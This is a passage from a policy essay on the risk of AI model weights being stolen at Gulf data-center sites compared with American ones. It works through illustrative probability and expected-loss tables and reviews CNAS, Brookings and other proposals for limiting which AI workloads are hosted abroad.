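American courts have been more useful, though slow. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge upheld the theft counts and dismissed the espionage counts. Ding is appealing. The State Department then sanctioned Ding's business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) puts the number of sanctioned entities at five. The prosecution and sanctions don't recover the documents, but they may deter other engineers. An engineer who copied files in Abu Dhabi for the Emirati security service would have no reason to expect a trial there.

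### One weaker site among several

A lab usually runs a popular model at several sites, and a thief needs only one of them. If the sites fail independently, the chance that at least one loses the weights is

1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

where each *p* is the chance of a theft at one site, so each bracket is that site's chance of holding.

The figures in this comparison are assumptions. Suppose a model is worth stealing for two years, and each of four American sites has a 3 percent chance of losing it in that time. There is perhaps a 5 to 10 percent chance that the Emirati leadership would order a theft within five years, or roughly 2 to 4 percent within two. If most such attempts succeeded, a Gulf site's total risk would be about 6 percent, double that of each American site. After a break with Washington, it might be 20 percent.

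| Fifth site | Risk at that site | Total risk, independent failures | Total risk, mostly shared causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11.5% | 5.9% |
| Another American site | 3% | 14.1% | 6.9% |
| Gulf site, good relations | 6% | 16.8% | 9.8% |
| Gulf site, after a break | 20% | 29.2% | 23.2% |

If failures at each site are independent, a Gulf site in good times adds about as much risk as two more American sites would. A lab that worries about theft should therefore also consider how many copies of its weights it keeps in the US. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, made a similar point to Fortune about Mythos, saying that a leak became more likely as Anthropic gave more companies access.

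But failures at different sites aren't independent. One stolen administrator login or one flaw in the lab's software could expose every copy at once. The last column shows the risk if shared causes like these account for 2 of the 3 percentage points at an American site. The total is lower because four sites with the same weakness are not much riskier than one. A fifth American site adds only 1 point, while the Gulf site adds almost 4, because the host state's advantages exist only on its own territory. Shared weaknesses therefore make the location matter more relative to the number of sites.

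The UAE plans to disperse its campus. A single government would decide whether to steal the weights, so the risks at the sites wouldn't be independent. If five Emirati sites each had a 20 percent risk, the chance of losing the weights at one or more would be much closer to 20 percent than to the 67 percent that independent risks would give. Dispersal also wouldn't make theft harder, because the host could choose the site with the weakest defenses.

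A break-in could also spread to other sites. If the Gulf site shares logins and keys with the lab's American sites, a thief who steals an old model in Abu Dhabi may also reach the newest one in Texas. Sending only old models to the Gulf protects the new ones only if the Gulf site has its own logins and keys.

By the same formula, location matters less when the other sites are weaker. Choosing the Gulf over one more American site adds risk equal to the gap between the two sites' risks, multiplied by the chance that no one steals the model from any of the other sites. With a gap of 17 percentage points and a 3 percent risk at each American site, the location adds 15 points. If Harris and Harris are right that American sites are much weaker, say 30 percent each, the same gap adds only 4 points, because there is already a 76 percent chance that someone steals the model from one of the other sites.

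That result assumes that it doesn't matter who steals the model. If China stole it from Texas, the UAE still wouldn't have it, so a theft in Abu Dhabi would give it to another government. Weak security in Texas also doesn't reduce the harm if someone reads an Emirati customer's conversations in Abu Dhabi.

### What a theft would cost

Risk matters more at a site that holds something valuable. The next table multiplies an assumed cost of theft by the Gulf site's extra risk over an American one, which is 3 percentage points in good times and 17 after a break. The calculation excludes the chance that someone has already stolen the same model elsewhere.

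| Workload | Assumed cost of a theft | Extra expected loss, good relations | Extra expected loss, after a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training run | $20 billion | $600 million | $3.4 billion |
| Serving the newest model | $5 billion | $150 million | $850 million |
| Serving an older model | $200 million | $6 million | $34 million |
| Customers' own computing | Near zero for the lab | Near zero | Near zero |

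Theft during a training run is the worst loss because the thief may get the model before its release, together with the code and some of the know-how. Training also benefits most from being kept in the US. A lab can cut a training cluster off from the internet, but not a model that answers customers. Online models lack the decades of testing behind encryption keys, as RAND's Sella Nevo points out in AI Frontiers. Isolation protects a training cluster against most remote attackers, but if the cluster is in Abu Dhabi rather than Texas, the host government could still send people into the building.

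Harris and Harris point out that a thief who takes the newest model wipes out the developer's lead in basic training. The developer may still stay ahead overall if it has far more chips to run the model on. It has less of a lead to lose with an older model, because open models may already be nearly as good. But customers' conversations are just as sensitive whichever model answers them, so the third row understates the harm to customers.

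Customers who rent chips bring their own data and models. If someone steals these, the customer bears the loss, and the lab loses nothing as long as its own weights are on a separate network.

A lab might decide that serving its newest model in Abu Dhabi is worth $150 million, which is half a percent of the planned cost of Stargate UAE. But part of the harm from a stolen frontier model would fall on other people, such as those a security service uses it to hack. The lab doesn't bear that harm, which is the best argument for a government rule instead of leaving the choice to companies.

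### Which proposals would keep work out

The published proposals mostly restrict only the most advanced work. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, proposes keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies and offering "subfrontier" computing to other partners. It supports secure data centers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards so that neither overtakes the United States in AI computing. Australia and Britain would get a larger role as trusted frontier partners.

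CNAS's reasons concern American leadership more than theft by a host country. It wants Washington to be able to find, use and secure the most important new capabilities, and it wants to keep computing power from China. It also wants to give other countries useful AI applications so that they want less frontier computing of their own. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy reach a similar position because they distrust the Gulf governments, and would keep the largest and most advanced operations outside the Gulf.

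Harris and Harris would go furthest. They argue that a superintelligence project has to stay in America, which would rule out even Britain. Their concern is Chinese espionage and sabotage, so their case for an American site doesn't depend on whether the alternative country is a democracy.

Brookings asks which workloads could go to which countries and under what conditions, rather than proposing a ban, and says the risks don't necessarily make foreign hosting unacceptable. It also treats inference for a lab's own research as sensitive, and a rule that covered only training would leave it out. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, funds the project, and Google has its own plans for a Saudi AI hub.

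None of these proposals would stop a lab from serving an older model in Abu Dhabi. CNAS separates frontier training from everything else, but it is unclear which category covers the newest released models, the ones Emirati customers most want.

### What nobody has measured

No public source counts attempts to steal weights in the United States or the Gulf, so nobody can calculate *p* for any site. American law does little to fill this gap. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), weight theft counts only if it results in death or injury.

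The state's emergency office told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover every cyber incident at an AI company. The public learned the details of the agents' break-in from OpenAI and from outside investigators the company had given access. Those investigators agreed not to examine whether OpenAI had responded properly.

Brookings plans to publish papers by about May 2027 that assess how likely and how severe different threats are. It will have to rely heavily on expert judgment unless companies share their records. A lab could produce better evidence by paying the same team to attack one of its sites in Texas and one in Abu Dhabi, and publishing how far the team got at each. Even that test would leave out the host country's police, because an American company can't hire them to take part.
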